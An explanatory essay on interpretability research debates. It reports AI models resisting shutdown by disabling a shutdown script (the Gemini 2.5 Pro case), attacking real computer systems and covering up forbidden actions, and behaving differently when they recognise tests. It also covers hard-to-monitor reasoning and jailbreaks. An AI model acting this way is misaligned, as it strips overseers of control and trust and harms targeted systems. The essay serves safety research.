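The team's favourite example of useful work came from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had shown no misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's existing tests, but it was unusually good at recognising tests. Without tracing a circuit, researchers took the difference in activations between prompts about being in a test and prompts about talking to a real user. When they subtracted this difference while the model ran, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose from 0% to about 8%.

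Some commenters on the post objected that important science often comes from curiosity, and that nobody could have planned the discoveries of Newton or Darwin around a measurable task. Nanda and colleagues agree that part of the field should be driven by curiosity, but argue that curiosity-driven work already attracts more researchers than its value warrants. They suggest checking every couple of weeks whether an open-ended project is making progress.

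A year later, Lindsey (2026) described a similar shift by Anthropic's interpretability team in *Interpretability team priorities update*. The team had mainly pursued a full account of networks' mechanisms, but now gives more weight to work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that reading a model's written reasoning may become a less reliable way to catch problems. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

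Another reason is the need to investigate incidents. AI systems, including Claude, have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators want to know what drove those decisions. This is a causal question, so the team still needs causal evidence, but the shift lets them answer it for a single incident without explaining the rest of the model.

### The case for mechanisms

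*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) sets a higher standard by defining mechanistic interpretability as producing explanations that are about the model itself, refer to things that exist in it, describe causal mechanisms and make claims that evidence could refute. Under this definition, neither a scaling law nor a forecast from sign-matching heads is a mechanistic explanation. Nanda and colleagues say their programme is broader than mechanistic interpretability, so the disagreement is partly about the name.

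Ayonrinde and Jaburi hold that a network's internal computation is already an implicit explanation of its outputs, and that researchers can extract it. They contrast this with treating a network as an oracle, which people believe only because it has been right before. They call an explanation explanatorily faithful if the intermediate values it predicts at each layer closely match the network's, so a circuit that only gives the same outputs doesn't qualify.

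An explanation based on the table program's leftover tally could meet this standard, so the separate requirement that an explanation be causal has to rule such cases out. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also acknowledge that the whole project depends on a conjecture they call explanatory optimism, which is that people can understand the algorithms networks learn when they generalise.

Joshi and colleagues reply to the pragmatic position more directly. They argue that success on a proxy task is evidence about the real goal only if it rules out internal explanations that would succeed on the proxy and fail on the goal. With the parentheses models, for example, perfect accuracy on familiar strings couldn't distinguish the equal-count rule from the nested rule, so a developer who used that accuracy as a proxy for nesting would have approved many models that failed later.

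Both sides cite the failure of sparse autoencoder probes on new data. Nanda and colleagues say it shows why proxy tasks are useful, since testing the probes corrected a mistaken expectation. Joshi and colleagues say that the training data hadn't determined which features should generalise, and that researchers could have predicted the failure by thinking about identifiability. This explanation is plausible, but they offered it after the result was known.

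The positions are closer than they seem. Nanda and colleagues warn that a lie detector might do well on a benchmark by catching only explicit statements such as "I should lie now", and they tell researchers to keep looking for ways a proxy could diverge from the goal, which amounts to looking for rival explanations. Joshi and colleagues allow stress tests as evidence alongside interventions. Running the parentheses models on the 1,000 test strings distinguishes the rules without changing any activations.

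Their demand matters for the steering result on Sonnet 4.5. Subtracting a vector raised the model's rate of bad behavior from 0% to 8%. The 8% could be how often the model behaves badly when it doesn't think it's in a test, but the subtraction might also have damaged the model and made it behave badly for unrelated reasons. To separate these explanations, one could subtract unrelated vectors of the same size, or make the tests more realistic and see whether a similar rate appears without steering.

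### A monitor, a repair and an assurance

Joshi and colleagues suggest that different tasks require different amounts of knowledge about a network's variables. Classification requires the least. If an invertible matrix A transforms the activations h into Ah, a linear probe with weights w can use wA⁻¹ instead and produce the same scores, because (wA⁻¹)(Ah) = wh. For steering, they think it may be enough to identify the group of dimensions that carries a concept, while editing a fact requires identifying the individual variables.

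**Monitoring.** In its pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic wanted to know when the model recognised a test without saying so. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one language model to describe an activation in words and another to reconstruct the activation from the description (*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*). The team used the descriptions to find cases of unspoken recognition, and corroborated them with other methods.

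An alarm based on such descriptions doesn't need a causal model if someone measures how often it is right. This check is essential because the training rewards accurate reconstruction and doesn't directly reward truthful descriptions. A critical post, *The pragmatic interpretability trap*, objects that the describing model can invent thoughts, and that nobody can trace which part of an activation led to a description. Auditors need causal knowledge to claim that the model behaved well because it had recognised the test. Such knowledge would also help them judge whether the alarm will still work after further training. On unfamiliar strings, a quarter of the sign-matching heads switched to attending to violations, and a monitor that relied on their usual pattern would have failed without warning.

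**Repair.** Nanda and colleagues investigated why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes resisted being shut down. While working through maths problems in a computer terminal, the model learned that it would be shut down before it could finish. Sometimes it disabled the shutdown script, even when told to allow the shutdown. Its written reasoning suggested that it was confused by conflicting instructions to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown. When the team stated in the prompt that shutdown took priority over everything else, the model always complied.

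This repair required causal knowledge only about the effect of the prompt. The experiment shows that clarifying the instructions removes the behaviour in this setting. It is weaker evidence that the model has no other motive to resist shutdown, since a forceful enough instruction might override such a motive too. Testing for another motive would require evidence from the model's activations, or settings where the instructions are clear but the model has something else to gain by staying on.

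**Assurance in new conditions.** Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has written that companies avoid using AI in some financial and safety-critical settings because they can't fully set limits on its behaviour. Jailbreaks, prompts that trick a model into answering requests it should refuse, make such limits hard to set. Joshi and colleagues point out that an intervention which increases refusals on tested prompts doesn't show that the model will refuse under a new kind of jailbreak. Nor does testing more prompts of the kinds already tried.

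A forecast like the one for parentheses could help if developers had many similar models and knew how each had responded to the new jailbreak. They can't have that record for a jailbreak nobody has invented yet, so they would need causal knowledge that gives them reason to think whatever produces refusals will keep working when the prompts change. Amodei hopes that looking inside models might one day make it possible to block all jailbreaks systematically. Nanda's aims are more modest. The summary of his July 2025 interview with Rob Wiblin suggests that detecting 90% of a model's concepts 90% of the time would be useful alongside other safeguards.

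Causal experiments on familiar prompts wouldn't provide that guarantee by themselves. In the parentheses models, backup mechanisms may have hidden the effect of an ablation on familiar strings but failed on unfamiliar ones. A refusal mechanism could have the same weakness, so developers would also have to find out which of its parts still work under the new conditions.
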